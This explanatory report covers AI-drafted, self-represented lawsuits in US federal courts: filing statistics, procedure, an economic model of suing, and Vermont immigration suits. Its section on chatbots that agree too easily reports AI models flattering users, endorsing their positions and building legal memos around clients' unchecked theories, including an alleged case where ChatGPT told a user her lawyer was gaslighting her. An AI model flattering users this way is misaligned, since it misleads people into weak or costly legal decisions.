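# AI-Drafted Lawsuits in US Federal Courts: Access to Justice and Court Overload

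## Suing in federal court without a lawyer

Anyone in the United States may bring a civil lawsuit without hiring a lawyer. Court records call such a person *pro se* (Latin for "for oneself"), or self-represented. For decades, fairly few people outside prison sued this way in federal court, largely because drafting a valid lawsuit is hard without legal training. According to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), the yearly number of self-represented cases has nearly doubled since OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text on request, in November 2022. People disagree about how much of the increase is due to AI and whether it is a good thing.

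### What federal courts hear

Each US state runs its own courts, which can hear almost any kind of dispute. The federal courts can hear only the kinds of case that the Constitution and Congress assign to them. A federal civil suit normally begins in one of 94 district courts. Together, these courts receive about 300,000 new civil suits a year, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

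Most suits get in by one of two routes. Either the claim arises under federal law, or the parties are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. (Suits by or against the federal government go to federal court as well.)

A tenant in Ohio whose landlord, also in Ohio, keeps a $2,000 deposit has to sue in state court, because state law governs deposits, both parties live in the same state and the sum is far too small for federal court. The same goes for most divorces, evictions, unpaid debts and car accidents, which is why state and local courts handle over 90% of civil litigation. Suppose instead that the landlord had no eviction order, and two city police officers held the tenant back while the landlord carried the furniture into the street. The tenant has a claim against the officers under federal civil rights law and can bring it in federal court, whatever the furniture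 was worth.

Going without a lawyer is ordinary in state courts. Tahk (2023) cites an estimate that in some of them 70% to 98% of cases involve at least one person without one. Often that person is the defendant, facing a landlord or a debt collector. In federal court it is usually the person suing. In fiscal years 2015 to 2022, plaintiffs were the only self-represented side in nearly four-fifths of the self-represented cases that Shah and Levy counted outside prisons. (The federal courts' fiscal year, or FY, runs from October 1 to September 30, so FY2025 ended on September 30, 2025.)

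Researchers have concentrated on the federal courts partly because the records are much better. The federal judiciary has recorded since 1995 whether each party had a lawyer, and nobody has comparable national data for the states. Shah and Levy did not measure AI's effect in state courts, but they reasonably suspect it has been larger there, because the rules are simpler and more people already represent themselves.

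### From complaint to judgment

A suit starts with a complaint, the document in which the plaintiff sets out the facts, the legal claim and the remedy sought. The tenant would also have to explain why a federal court has the power to hear the case. The federal judiciary publishes fill-in complaint forms for the kinds of suits that people often bring without a lawyer, and many districts run self-help centers that explain procedure.

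Each case receives a nature-of-suit code at filing, which identifies its category, such as civil rights or patent. The clerk's office then opens a docket, the case's official record. Every later motion, response, order or notice adds a docket entry, and researchers count these entries to estimate how much work a case creates for the court.

Filing a federal suit costs $405, or $411 if the suit begins on or after December 1, 2026. Congress set $350 of that by statute, in the U.S. Code's *District court; filing and miscellaneous fees; rules of court*. The rest is an administrative fee, which rises from $55 to $61 on that date under the *Miscellaneous Fee Schedules* of the Judicial Conference, the federal judges' policymaking body. All the suits in Shah and Levy's data were filed before the increase, when the total was at most $405, about double the median fee in state courts.

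A plaintiff who cannot afford the fee can apply for a fee waiver, which court papers call *in forma pauperis* ("as a poor person"). The waiver removes the duty to prepay the $350, and the U.S. Courts' *District Court Miscellaneous Fee Schedule* exempts people who have one from the administrative fee. A poor plaintiff outside prison can therefore sue without paying anything up front. These cases still take up court time, because a judge typically reads the complaint before the defendant has to respond, and must dismiss the case if the complaint is frivolous or states no valid claim.

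If the case survives that reading, or the plaintiff paid the fee, the defendant receives the complaint and usually has 21 days to respond. The defendant can file an answer, which admits or denies each allegation, or a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case at once because the complaint is legally or factually insufficient or the court lacks jurisdiction. If the judge grants the motion, the case ends without a trial, which is called a dismissal, although judges often let self-represented plaintiffs rewrite a defective complaint first.

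If the judge denies the motion, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, a stage called discovery. Either side can then ask for judgment without a trial by arguing that the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. Many cases settle during this process.

Very few people who sue without a lawyer reach trial. Mark Gough and Emily Taylor Poppe's *(Un)Changing Rates of Pro Se Litigation in Federal Court* (2020) examined two decades of federal cases and found that 0.5% of those with a self-represented plaintiff reached trial, compared with 1.1% of those where both sides had lawyers. The first few documents therefore matter a great deal for someone suing alone, and they are also the ones a chatbot can most easily help to write.

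### The right to sue alone, and what a complaint must contain

The right to represent oneself in federal civil cases comes from Section 35 of the Judiciary Act, which became law on September 24, 1789, one day before Congress proposed the Bill of Rights to the states. The Act does not provide lawyers for people who want one. Criminal defendants who cannot afford a lawyer are generally entitled to one at public expense, but civil plaintiffs generally are not. Researchers call the difference between people's civil legal needs and the legal help they get the justice gap. The Legal Services Corporation, the main national funder of civil legal aid, measures this gap by survey.

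Judges make some allowance for plaintiffs who draft their own papers. The leading case is *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), in which a district court had dismissed a prisoner's self-written complaint without letting him present evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this was an error, because judges must hold such complaints to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers". Lawyers call this duty liberal construction. In practice, a judge will overlook a missing heading or the wrong statute number and look for a valid claim in a muddled account.

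Two later Supreme Court rulings set a stricter standard for all plaintiffs' complaints. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court required a complaint to contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) it confirmed that this requirement covers all federal civil suits. A judge first sets aside any statement that is merely a legal conclusion, then assumes that the remaining factual allegations are true and asks whether they make it plausible, not just possible, that the defendant broke the law. According to Shah and Levy, most state courts require only that the complaint tell the other side what the dispute is about.

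Suppose the tenant's complaint reads, in full: "The police and my landlord conspired to violate my civil rights. I seek $500,000." It fails because "conspired" and "violate my civil rights" are legal conclusions, and no facts remain once the judge sets them aside. A better version would give the date, name the two officers, and describe how they held the tenant in the hallway while the landlord, who had no court order, emptied the apartment. That version would probably survive, even if it had spelling mistakes and cited no statute.

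There is some tension between *Haines* and the newer rulings. When the Court decided *Haines* in 1972, it used a much more forgiving test, which let a judge dismiss a case only if it was "beyond doubt" that the plaintiff could prove no set of facts supporting the claim. The Court abandoned that test in *Twombly*. But two weeks later, in *Erickson v. Pardus*, it repeated that judges must read self-represented complaints generously, so both rules bind. Under the usual reading of the two, a judge should be generous about how the plaintiff states the facts but cannot supply facts the plaintiff left out.

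A federal judge may have to decide whether a complaint is plausible before anything else has happened in the case, and a confused complaint takes longer to assess than a clear one. Shah and Levy give this as one reason federal cases burden judges from the start in a way that state cases often do not.

### Two decades near 11%

Judges and court administrators have worried about rising self-representation since at least the 1990s. Gough and Taylor Poppe checked whether it was rising, using federal civil cases filed from 1999 to 2018. Among non-prisoner cases, an average of 11.7% had a self-represented party, with no significant trend in the share. In Shah and Levy's data, which start in FY2005, the share also stayed around 11% until FY2022.

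The share was near 11% overall, but in Gough and Taylor Poppe's data it fell to 9.9% in 2006 and climbed to 13.8% in 2012, so it varied by several points even before people had chatbots. Shah and Levy report 16.8% for FY2025, well above the 2012 peak. The share also differed by type of case. A third of civil rights cases outside employment had a self-represented party, compared with 2% of product liability cases.

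These figures leave out prisoners. With prisoners included, the share for 1999 to 2018 was 28%. Prisoners brought roughly two-thirds of the self-represented cases in Gough and Taylor Poppe's data, and around nine in ten prisoner cases had no lawyer on at least one side. Press reports sometimes use figures that include prisoners without explaining this. ABA Journal, for instance, puts self-represented filings at about a third of all federal civil suits and appeals.

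Researchers count prisoners separately because different things drive their filings. In 2016 a Supreme Court decision about criminal sentencing led to a 500% jump in motions to vacate a sentence, which had nothing to do with how easy it was to write a complaint. Congress has also created separate rules for people in and out of prison, as Resnik, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lawyerless Litigants, Filing Fees, Transaction Costs, and the Federal Courts*. For example, prisoners with a fee waiver still owe $350, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Fee Schedule*.

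Shah and Levy also exclude organized mass litigation because it would have overwhelmed the rest of the data. In FY2020, it brought one Florida district 196,000 self-represented filings, over 1,400 times the district's normal level.

### How the debate began

Anand Shah of MIT and Joshua Levy of the University of Southern California, both doctoral candidates, dated their study March 2026. 404 Media published an early account of it, *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, but Levy told the site that the net benefit to society was "an open question" because more people could get into court but might have to wait longer.

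Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026), published on May 20, described a contrasting case. Amr Abouelmagd had fought a cross-border custody suit against his ex-wife up to the Supreme Court, and neither of them had used a lawyer. He had relied on friends, court clerks and ChatGPT, and in December Justice Sonia Sotomayor issued an order in his favor.

*Artificial Intelligence Floods Court Dockets with Home-Brewed Lawsuits* (2026), published in The New York Times on May 25, brought the story to a much wider public. It focused on frivolous suits and quoted Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, who called the filings "an existential threat to the federal courts".

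Gizmodo's *Random People Armed with AI and No Lawyer* then reported that the study had found self-represented plaintiffs were changing the legal landscape "for the worse". This overstates Shah and Levy's argument that courts face a larger burden, which is compatible with the change being worthwhile overall. The article also criticized the Times' portrait of one frequent filer as close to mean, and ended with sympathy for people whom institutions and politicians have let down and whose only remaining recourse is a lawsuit.

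By July the disagreement was more explicit. In MIT Technology Review's *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), Judge Braswell linked the rise to AI, partly because she sees AI use in the filings and has learned to recognize its prose. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) objected to the study's explanation and tone, and pointed to household debt and reduced federal enforcement as other reasons people might be suing without a lawyer.

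Those who stress access to justice say that AI gives people who could never afford a lawyer a workable way to bring a real grievance to a judge. In their view, calling these litigants a burden blames them for using the only help they can afford.

People concerned about court overload say that AI produces weak or meritless filings faster than the limited number of judges can read them. The resulting delay affects everyone with a case in federal court, including self-represented people with good claims.

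## How a chatbot changes the decision to sue

Most people with a legal problem never file anything, partly because of the price of a lawyer and partly because many of them do not think of the problem as a legal one. Arbel, in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (2025), explains this with a model from legal sociology called "naming, blaming, claiming". A person has to notice an injury, attribute it to someone rather than to bad luck, and see it as a violation of rights for which the other party owes a remedy. Sociologists believe most potential lawsuits disappear somewhere in this process, although data are scarce. Arbel mentions a housekeeper in Queens whose employers promised $600 a week and paid $300. Someone in that position will probably say the family "stiffed" her, and may never think of it as a breach of contract.

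### From grievance to complaint

Arbel tested what a chatbot does at this early point by telling ChatGPT that a landlord wanted the tenant to pay for fixing mold in the basement. ChatGPT answered that this is typically the landlord's responsibility, and suggested reading the lease and perhaps consulting a lawyer. A lawyer would find the answer generic, but within seconds it turns a worry into a claim against a particular person. The answer would be wrong if the tenant had caused the damp, so a careful adviser would ask about that first.

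The person then has to choose a court. The tenant from the earlier example can sue the two police officers in federal court but has to take a dispute over the deposit to state court. A chatbot that has the facts can explain this, but exceptions are riskier. VOLS's training slides for volunteer lawyers, *Writs of Mandamus to Address Immigration Backlogs* (2025), point out that people whose citizenship applications have stalled for 120 days after the interview can sue only where they live. If they ask a chatbot in general terms how to sue over a late immigration decision, they could easily get the rule for most applicants, which doesn't apply to them.

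Finding the law used to require a law library or a paid database. Now the tenant can describe the eviction to a chatbot and ask which statute covers it. A good chatbot should name Section 1983, the federal law that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights. In test results that Shah and Levy cite, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 83% at spotting legal issues and 90% at working out what result a rule produces. Later models are better, though chatbots still sometimes invent court decisions.

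Easy access to legal sources may tempt people to cite too much law in their complaints. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases and in a mixed category of suits under other statutes. Some complaints were flagged as probably written with AI, based on their vocabulary and sentence patterns. Among complaints that did not use a court's fill-in form, the flagged ones had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the rest. But citations do little to help a complaint that lacks the facts to make its claim plausible.

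A chatbot's legal advice depends on the facts the user types in, and laypeople leave out a lot. *LexPilot* (2026) reports a small experiment in China in which 16 undergraduates looked at the facts of real civil cases for two minutes each, then wrote requests for legal advice from memory. The eight law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered key to the dispute, while the eight other students included 68.1% in messages of similar length. People probably remember their own cases better than a stranger's, but they may still leave out facts they don't realize are important.

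A lawyer would fill the gaps in a client's account by asking questions. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2026) tested how well 26 AI models do this. It turned 461 court cases, 197 of them from US federal courts, into simulated clients who knew only their own side. Each model interviewed the client for up to ten turns, then wrote a legal memo. The top scorer, GPT-5.5, picked up 84% of the facts that experts had listed but met only 58% of their requirements for follow-up and checking questions. Models did better with clients who argued back than with those who deferred to them or gave short, reluctant answers, who are probably the people who most need guidance.

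The last job is the paperwork, which can defeat people over small technicalities. For example, the cover sheet for a federal civil suit asks for the basis of the court's jurisdiction, and a person suing a federal agency has to tick "U.S. Government Defendant" even though the case also raises a federal question. Chatbots are good at this sort of task. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, reports in *How AI Is Transforming Employment Litigation* that AI has "taken away the intimidation factor" for plaintiffs who might once have struggled with local court rules. Judge Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, told MIT Technology Review that she generally understands litigants' arguments better when they have used AI, although she has to watch for errors.

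Some people litigate successfully with a chatbot's help. The Independent describes Lynn White of Long Beach, California, who could not afford a lawyer and had already lost an eviction case with a court-appointed one. On appeal, she used ChatGPT and Perplexity to examine the judge's decisions, research case law and draft her responses. She won and avoided more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent. White was defending a state case, not deciding whether to file a federal one, but the research and drafting are much the same.

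### When suing is worth it

Cheaper drafting leads to a lawsuit only if suing beats the alternatives. Shah and Levy set this out in a simple economic model, in which a person with a claim compares three options:

- **Hire a lawyer:** the expected payoff with a lawyer, minus the lawyer's price.
- **Sue alone:** the expected payoff alone, minus the cost of the effort.
- **Do not sue:** zero.

The person picks whichever is highest. The expected payoff is the amount at stake multiplied by the chance of getting it, so a 5% chance of $30,000 counts as $1,500. In the model, people who sue alone also choose how hard to work on the case. Each additional bit of effort improves the payoff less and is more burdensome than the last, so at some point they stop.

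AI makes each legal task easier. It may also raise what a person can expect to gain by suing without a lawyer, either because the filings are better or because the person learns of a claim from the chatbot. Lawyers can use AI too, but Shah and Levy expect them to benefit less because they could already write an adequate complaint.

The two cases in this table are invented examples. A lawyer costs $10,000, enough for about 34 hours at the average hourly rate of $292 that Arbel cites. AI cuts the cost of effort from $2,500 to $600 and changes nothing else.

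| | Entrant before AI | Entrant with AI | Switcher before AI | Switcher with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a lawyer | $8,000 − $10,000 = −$2,000 | −$2,000 | $15,000 − $10,000 = $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Sue alone | $1,500 − $2,500 = −$1,000 | $1,500 − $600 = $900 | $6,000 − $2,500 = $3,500 | $6,000 − $600 = $5,400 |
| Do not sue | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Choice | Stays out | Sues alone | Hires a lawyer | Sues alone |

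An entrant sues only because AI made it cheaper. This entrant would still sue after paying the $405 filing fee, since $900 more than covers it. A switcher would have sued anyway, but with a lawyer. Here the switcher gives up $9,000 in expected payoff to save $9,400 in costs, a gain of only $400, so dropping the lawyer would be a mistake if the switcher even slightly overestimated the chances of winning alone.

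Shah and Levy also derive a formula for how much AI should raise the self-represented share. They define a lawyer's value to a litigant as the extra payoff the lawyer brings plus the effort the lawyer saves. People hire a lawyer when this value is at least the price, *p*. AI lowers the value by some amount *a*, so the people who change their minds are those for whom it was at least *p* but less than *p* + *a*. These people make up roughly *a·f(p)* of all litigants, where *f(p)* measures how densely litigants' values cluster around the price.

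This formula covers switchers but not entrants. In the illustration, *a* is $1,900, so the formula captures people who valued a lawyer at between $10,000 and $11,900. That range includes the switcher, who valued one at $11,500 ($9,000 of extra payoff plus $2,500 of effort). The entrant valued one at only $9,000, and so already preferred suing alone to hiring a lawyer, but stayed out of court because suing alone was worth less than zero. The formula leaves out that comparison with zero because it takes the group of people who sue as given. Shah and Levy's wording is a bit confusing, since they describe the people in the range as those who "enter", but they say their model allows for both groups.

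They use the formula to predict that the self-represented share will rise most in types of case where many people already sued alone. That is plausible, but only people who valued a lawyer at just above the price can switch. A high share before AI means that many people valued a lawyer at less than the price, and it takes an extra assumption to conclude that many others valued one at just above it.

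Court statistics can help distinguish entrants from switchers, because only switchers reduce the number of represented cases. In a set of 1,000 suits, of which 110 are self-represented, 50 people switching would raise the self-represented share to 16% and reduce represented cases from 890 to 840. If 50 people entered instead, the share would rise to 15.2% and represented cases would stay at 890. Shah and Levy call actual represented filings essentially constant, and Cohen-Sasson finds that the quarterly average fell by only 3.2%, with no clear evidence that self-represented suits are displacing lawyers. This suggests that most of the new self-represented plaintiffs are entrants, unless new clients happened to replace the ones that lawyers lost.

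Cohen-Sasson also found that 79% of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others. This is evidence against a few habitual filers accounting for the AI-flagged complaints. It is weaker evidence about entrants, because the sample contains only self-represented complaints and a switcher who had always used a lawyer would also look like a newcomer.

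Neither person in the illustration considers how suing affects other people. The entrant sues for an expected gain of $900, but the opponent may have to spend several thousand dollars on a lawyer to respond, and usually cannot recover that money even after winning. A judge also has to spend time on the case. A suit can also benefit others, for instance if the tenant's suit leads the police department to stop helping with illegal evictions. So a suit that has become worth filing may leave society better or worse off.

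Arbel also points out that the old barriers kept out abusive suits along with good ones. For example, companies that buy unpaid debts often don't sue for less than $500 or $1,000. If AI makes suing cheaper for tenants, it also makes suing cheaper for these companies.

### Immigration suits in Vermont

The most extreme local example of this calculation is in Vermont, where people without lawyers filed about 45 federal suits a year before the surge. They filed 307 in FY2023, 1,121 in FY2024 and 1,018 in FY2025. Nearly all of the additional suits were against the head of U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides applications for green cards and citizenship.

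Some applicants to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) had been waiting two years or more for routine decisions. Such applicants can ask a federal court for a writ of mandamus, which orders an official to carry out a duty. The writ would require USCIS to decide the application, but not to approve it. Vermont appealed to applicants because its federal court is small and quick, and because permissive rules let people sue the agency's director there. From 2023, online groups of applicants shared instructions for using AI to draft the papers and suing in Vermont without a lawyer.

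Shah and Levy reproduce parts of one such guide, a Reddit post from December 2024. Its writer, who had no legal knowledge, had Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot, draft the petition. Because the writer did not trust AI alone, they paid a lawyer on the freelancing site Fiverr $150 to review and polish the draft. The guide also lists the officials to name as defendants. MIT Technology Review calls the post viral and mentions it just before describing the jump in Vermont's numbers. The post shows how people were preparing these petitions, but it cannot have started the surge, because FY2024 had already ended when it appeared.

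*Filing Mandamus Pro Se* (Xha Cha, 2025), a post on an immigration forum, puts the usual price of a lawyer for a mandamus suit at $5,000 to $8,000. A lawyer may also add less than in most other cases, because the suit can succeed just by getting the agency's attention. Another forum user drafted one of these suits with ChatGPT and reported that USCIS approved the application within about a week, after which a government lawyer asked for the case to be dropped. People whose suits failed are presumably less likely to post about them. In the model, the payoff from suing without a lawyer is close to the payoff with one, so almost anyone who can draft the papers for $150 and a few evenings' work is better off without a lawyer.

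It is hard to tell how many of these plaintiffs would not have sued without AI. Before AI, plaintiffs represented themselves in only 6% of cases in the relevant immigration category, so most people who sued over delays were paying a lawyer. Some of the Vermont plaintiffs would probably have done the same, while others would have kept waiting.

AI was also not the only cause. Bloomberg Tax's *Immigrants Take to Court in Record Numbers as Backlogs Pile Up* (2022) reported, four months before ChatGPT came out, that suits over immigration delays were on course to exceed 6,200 that fiscal year, nearly triple the number two years earlier. Federal courts received 943 immigration suits in February 2023, then a monthly record, according to LexisNexis' *Immigration Processing Delays Prompt Record Number of Mandamus Lawsuits in Federal Court* (2023). The backlog explains why so many people wanted to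 sue, but not why they began doing so alone and in Vermont, where self-represented filings had stayed flat through FY2022 while delay suits nearly tripled nationally.

The guides and AI explain that part better, but it is unclear how much AI contributed beyond the guides. People can copy a shared template without a chatbot, and the forum post on lawyers' prices links to a template. A chatbot helps more with the parts that differ from person to person. VOLS tells volunteer lawyers to gather facts showing why this client's delay is unreasonable, such as a job offer or a dying relative abroad, and to consider cheaper steps, such as a request to expedite the application or an inquiry through a member of Congress. Someone who copies a template may miss these facts and alternatives.

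Shah and Levy regard the Vermont suits as legitimate, since each plaintiff had a real application and a specific complaint about the delay. The suits also matter little for the national figures. Removing Vermont lowers the national self-represented share by at most 0.48 percentage points, from 17.09% to 16.61% in FY2024. (These shares come from a case-level database that gives higher figures than the courts' annual tables, the source of the 16.8% for FY2025.)

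### Chatbots that agree too easily

In the model, people know their expected payoff, but in reality they have to guess it, and a chatbot can influence the guess. Suppose a claim is worth $300 on average to someone suing without a lawyer, and the effort of suing with AI costs $600. That person would do better not to sue. If a chatbot makes the claim seem worth $1,500, the person will sue and lose $300 on average. Lawyers correct some of these mistakes by turning down weak cases. Someone who relies on a chatbot instead loses that check, unless the chatbot tells users when their cases are weak.

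Chatbots tend to agree with or flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), a study in *Science*, AI models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than human respondents did. Participants who discussed a real personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Most of the 2,400 participants preferred the flattering version, according to Fortune (2026), so AI companies may have little commercial reason to remove it. The study concerned personal advice, but a dispute with an employer or landlord is fairly similar.

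In the DLawBench interviews, models often accepted the client's theory of the case and used their legal knowledge to support it. One simulated client believed that an employer had underpaid wages. Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the facts and made no unsupported statements, but it built its memo around the client's theory without checking whether the employer had ever promised the disputed bonus. It scored zero on the legal issues that experts had identified. Even GPT-5.5 scored only 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning overall.

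Zhang and colleagues call this legal sycophancy, but some of it could be ordinary weak reasoning, because they did not compare clients who wanted different answers. Labs have since released stronger models. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* proposes a cleaner test in which a chatbot gets the same facts twice, with the user hinting at a preferred conclusion only once, to see whether its assessment changes. The chatbot should also change its answer when an important fact changes, because one that always disagrees would be just as useless as one that always agrees.

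The same article discusses the insurer Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Nippon, a woman who had settled a disability claim asked her lawyer to reopen it, and he refused because she had signed a release. She gave his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. It answered yes. She then fired her lawyers and filed a motion that ChatGPT had drafted, followed by dozens of other papers. If these allegations are true, she had received correct professional advice and rejected it because of a chatbot's answer. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case.

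Sycophantic advice can still be better than no advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested a measurably sycophantic chatbot on a broad set of decisions and found that, on average, it made people more accurate where there was a correct answer. The chatbot also tended to bring people's choices closer together, and making it more sycophantic weakened this effect but did not drive their choices apart. Users also became more confident, which is fine when the advice is right. According to the study, flattery might do more harm where people's identities are at stake, which may well be the case for someone who feels wronged enough to sue. Cohen-Sasson suggests that sycophancy leads people to file weak claims they sincerely believe in, but has not tested this, and nobody seems to have measured how many suits begin this way.

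Judges see this overconfidence. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told MIT Technology Review that self-represented people often get bad advice from ChatGPT about what their case is worth. One plaintiff who had slipped and fallen in a store wanted $700,000, far more than the claim justified. Goddard asked whether the figure came from ChatGPT, and the plaintiff mumbled, "Well …". Goddard then explained the law and suggested a lower amount. Flattery may not have produced the number, since ChatGPT may have had too little information about the injury.

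Inflated expectations also make cases harder to settle. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that defends employers, reports that self-represented plaintiffs make "astronomical demands", partly because of AI, and that employers then fight in court instead of settling early. The firm has an interest in describing plaintiffs' demands as unreasonable, but the logic is sound. A person who expects $700,000 will reject an offer of $15,000, even if that is more than the case is worth.

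## How many more people are suing without lawyers, and whether AI is the cause

Shah and Levy took their counts from two official sources. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes a yearly table with the number of self-represented and represented cases in every district. The Integrated Database of the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, has a record for each case and a code for which side lacked a lawyer. Together, the sources cover more than 4.5 million non-prisoner cases from FY2005 to FY2026.

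In the annual tables, self-represented cases averaged 23,210 a year from FY2005 to FY2022, then rose to 27,370 in FY2023, 31,478 in FY2024 and 41,490 in FY2025. The FY2025 count is 79% above the earlier average, an increase that people round up to "nearly doubled". The self-represented share of cases rose by only about half, from roughly 11% to 16.8%, because the total number of cases also grew.

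News reports sometimes confuse the number of lawsuits filed without a lawyer with the share. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* correctly said that the number had "nearly doubled". Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* described the share as "roughly doubling", which is true only of the last quarter of FY2025. The number of cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer came closest to exactly doubling, rising from an average of 19,705 a year from FY2015 to FY2022 to 39,167 in FY2025.

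These figures count cases, and one person can file several. Shah and Levy roughly checked for repeat filers by matching last names. They found that existing filers are suing somewhat more often, but that new filers account for much more of the increase. So the number of people suing without lawyers has probably risen almost as much as the number of cases they file.

### Reading the official tables

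| | Self-represented cases | Represented cases | Share in the annual tables | Share in the case database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI (average) | 23,210 | about 193,000 | about 11% | about 14% |
| FY2023 | 27,370 | 213,506 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| FY2024 | 31,478 | 185,687 | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| FY2025 | 41,490 | 205,890 | 16.8% | 19.9% |

The annual tables give quite different totals. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District* lists 41,788 self-represented non-prisoner cases for FY2025. The earlier U.S. Courts tables list 54,675 for FY2024 and 39,408 for FY2023. Taken at face value, these figures show that self-represented non-prisoner suits fell by 24% in FY2025.

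The fall comes from the Northern District of Florida, which Shah and Levy leave out because of its mass litigation over earplugs. It had 23,197 self-represented cases in FY2024 and 298 in FY2025. Subtracting this district from the official totals gives exactly their counts. The Congressional Research Service (2025) names the earplug litigation as one reason that civil filings of all kinds dropped after 2023.

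The number of self-represented cases was already well above its old average in FY2023, when ChatGPT was available for ten months. Their share stayed nearly flat, going from 11.6% to 11.4%, because lawyers also filed an unusually large number of cases, so the flat share doesn't rule out an effect from AI. Represented filings then fell by about 27,800 nationally in FY2024. They fell by almost as much, 26,700, in New Jersey, southern Florida and eastern Louisiana combined. This concentration suggests mass litigation, which Shah and Levy removed from the annual tables only for northern Florida. They removed it everywhere in the case database, where the self-represented share rose from 14.1% to 14.9% in FY2023.

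The self-represented share jumped to 14.5% in FY2024 partly because represented filings fell. Had they stayed at their FY2023 level, the share would have been 12.8%. Represented filings had mostly recovered by FY2025, so nearly all of the two-year rise in the share comes from additional self-represented suits.

Mass litigation also explains most of the gap between the two FY2025 shares, 16.8% in the annual tables and 19.9% in the case database. Lawyers file most mass-litigation cases, so excluding them shrinks the total and raises the self-represented share. The case database also has about 2,650 more self-represented cases for that year. Either share can be used, but a comparison over time has to use the same source throughout. Comparing the 11% from the annual tables with the 19.9% from the case database would overstate the rise by about three percentage points.

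Cohen-Sasson used the same case database but counted only cases with a self-represented plaintiff. Their share was 11.33% from FY2008 until ChatGPT's release and 16.94% from then until the end of FY2025. The second figure happens to be close to Shah and Levy's 16.8%, but it is an average over nearly three years. The share averaged 19.59% over the last four quarters and reached 22.30% in the final one.

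The trend in represented cases also depends on the source. Shah and Levy call it flat, while Cohen-Sasson found a slight drop in the quarterly average, from 31,654 to 30,637. In the annual tables, the FY2025 figure is about 7% above the earlier average. Cohen-Sasson included only "original" filings, which makes the sample about a third smaller and apparently leaves out suits that moved from state to federal court.

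The decline in represented cases that Cohen-Sasson found puts a rough upper limit on how many plaintiffs switched from hiring a lawyer to representing themselves. Cases with self-represented plaintiffs rose by about 2,270 a quarter, while represented cases fell by about 1,020. Unless lawyers replaced lost clients with new ones, switchers make up less than half of the increase. The true figure is probably much lower, because represented civil rights cases rose and the fall in suits under miscellaneous federal statutes began before ChatGPT.

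### Immigration detention and the FY2026 count

Immigration enforcement could distort these numbers. People in immigration detention can file a habeas corpus petition, which asks a judge to make the government justify holding them. Shah and Levy say they excluded petitions under the general habeas statute, but their list of non-prisoner case types includes a code for immigrant detainees' petitions. Before AI, detainees filed 55% of these petitions without a lawyer.

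For FY2025 the distortion is small. In *Surge in Immigration Lawsuits Hits Record High in 2026* (2026), TRAC, a research group that analyzes federal court records, counted 105 detention petitions in March 2025, 733 in September, and 2,074 over those seven months. If the first five months of the fiscal year ran at the March rate, the full year had about 2,600. The earlier average was about 1,200 a year, based on Shah and Levy's figure of 9,591 petitions. (They label that figure a yearly average, but it makes sense only as an eight-year total.) So FY2025 had perhaps 1,400 extra petitions. If no lawyer worked on any of them, removing them would lower the share of cases filed without a lawyer in the case database from 19.9% to about 19.4%.

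Petitions for detained immigrants probably don't affect the headline figure of 16.8%, because the annual tables seem to count them with prisoners' petitions. In Massachusetts, lawyers filed 39 prisoner petitions in FY2024 and 279 in FY2025. In the Southern District of California, the number rose from 23 to 202. These increases are hard to explain except by lawyers filing for detained immigrants.

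TRAC counted 31,357 detention petitions between October 2025 and March 2026, twelve times the estimated total for all of FY2025. Any FY2026 count that includes these petitions will reflect immigration arrests as well as any effect of AI.

U.S. Courts has not yet published a full count for FY2026. The civil tables it had listed by August ran to June 30, and none for FY2026 separated self-represented cases from the rest. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* relays a partial count of 29,323 as of May. At most eight months of the fiscal year had passed by then, so this implies a yearly pace of at least about 44,000, above the FY2025 total. But the count may include detention petitions, so it is weak evidence that the underlying growth continued.

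### What it would take to show that AI is the cause

Shah and Levy had no control group, because everyone with an internet connection got ChatGPT at the same time, so they could only compare each court with its own past. In the paper, they write that the rise is "difficult to rationalize without generative AI playing a role", but say they do not claim to have identified a causal effect. Shah went further in comments to Law360 Pulse, calling the results "overwhelmingly only really consistent with a general-purpose technology". Cohen-Sasson told the same outlet, "It has to be something to do with the emergence of AI."

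Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state courts, thinks these researchers have not answered the important question: "Is AI driving litigation that otherwise would not have come to court?" People now use AI to write almost everything, and many would therefore use it for a complaint they were going to file anyway.

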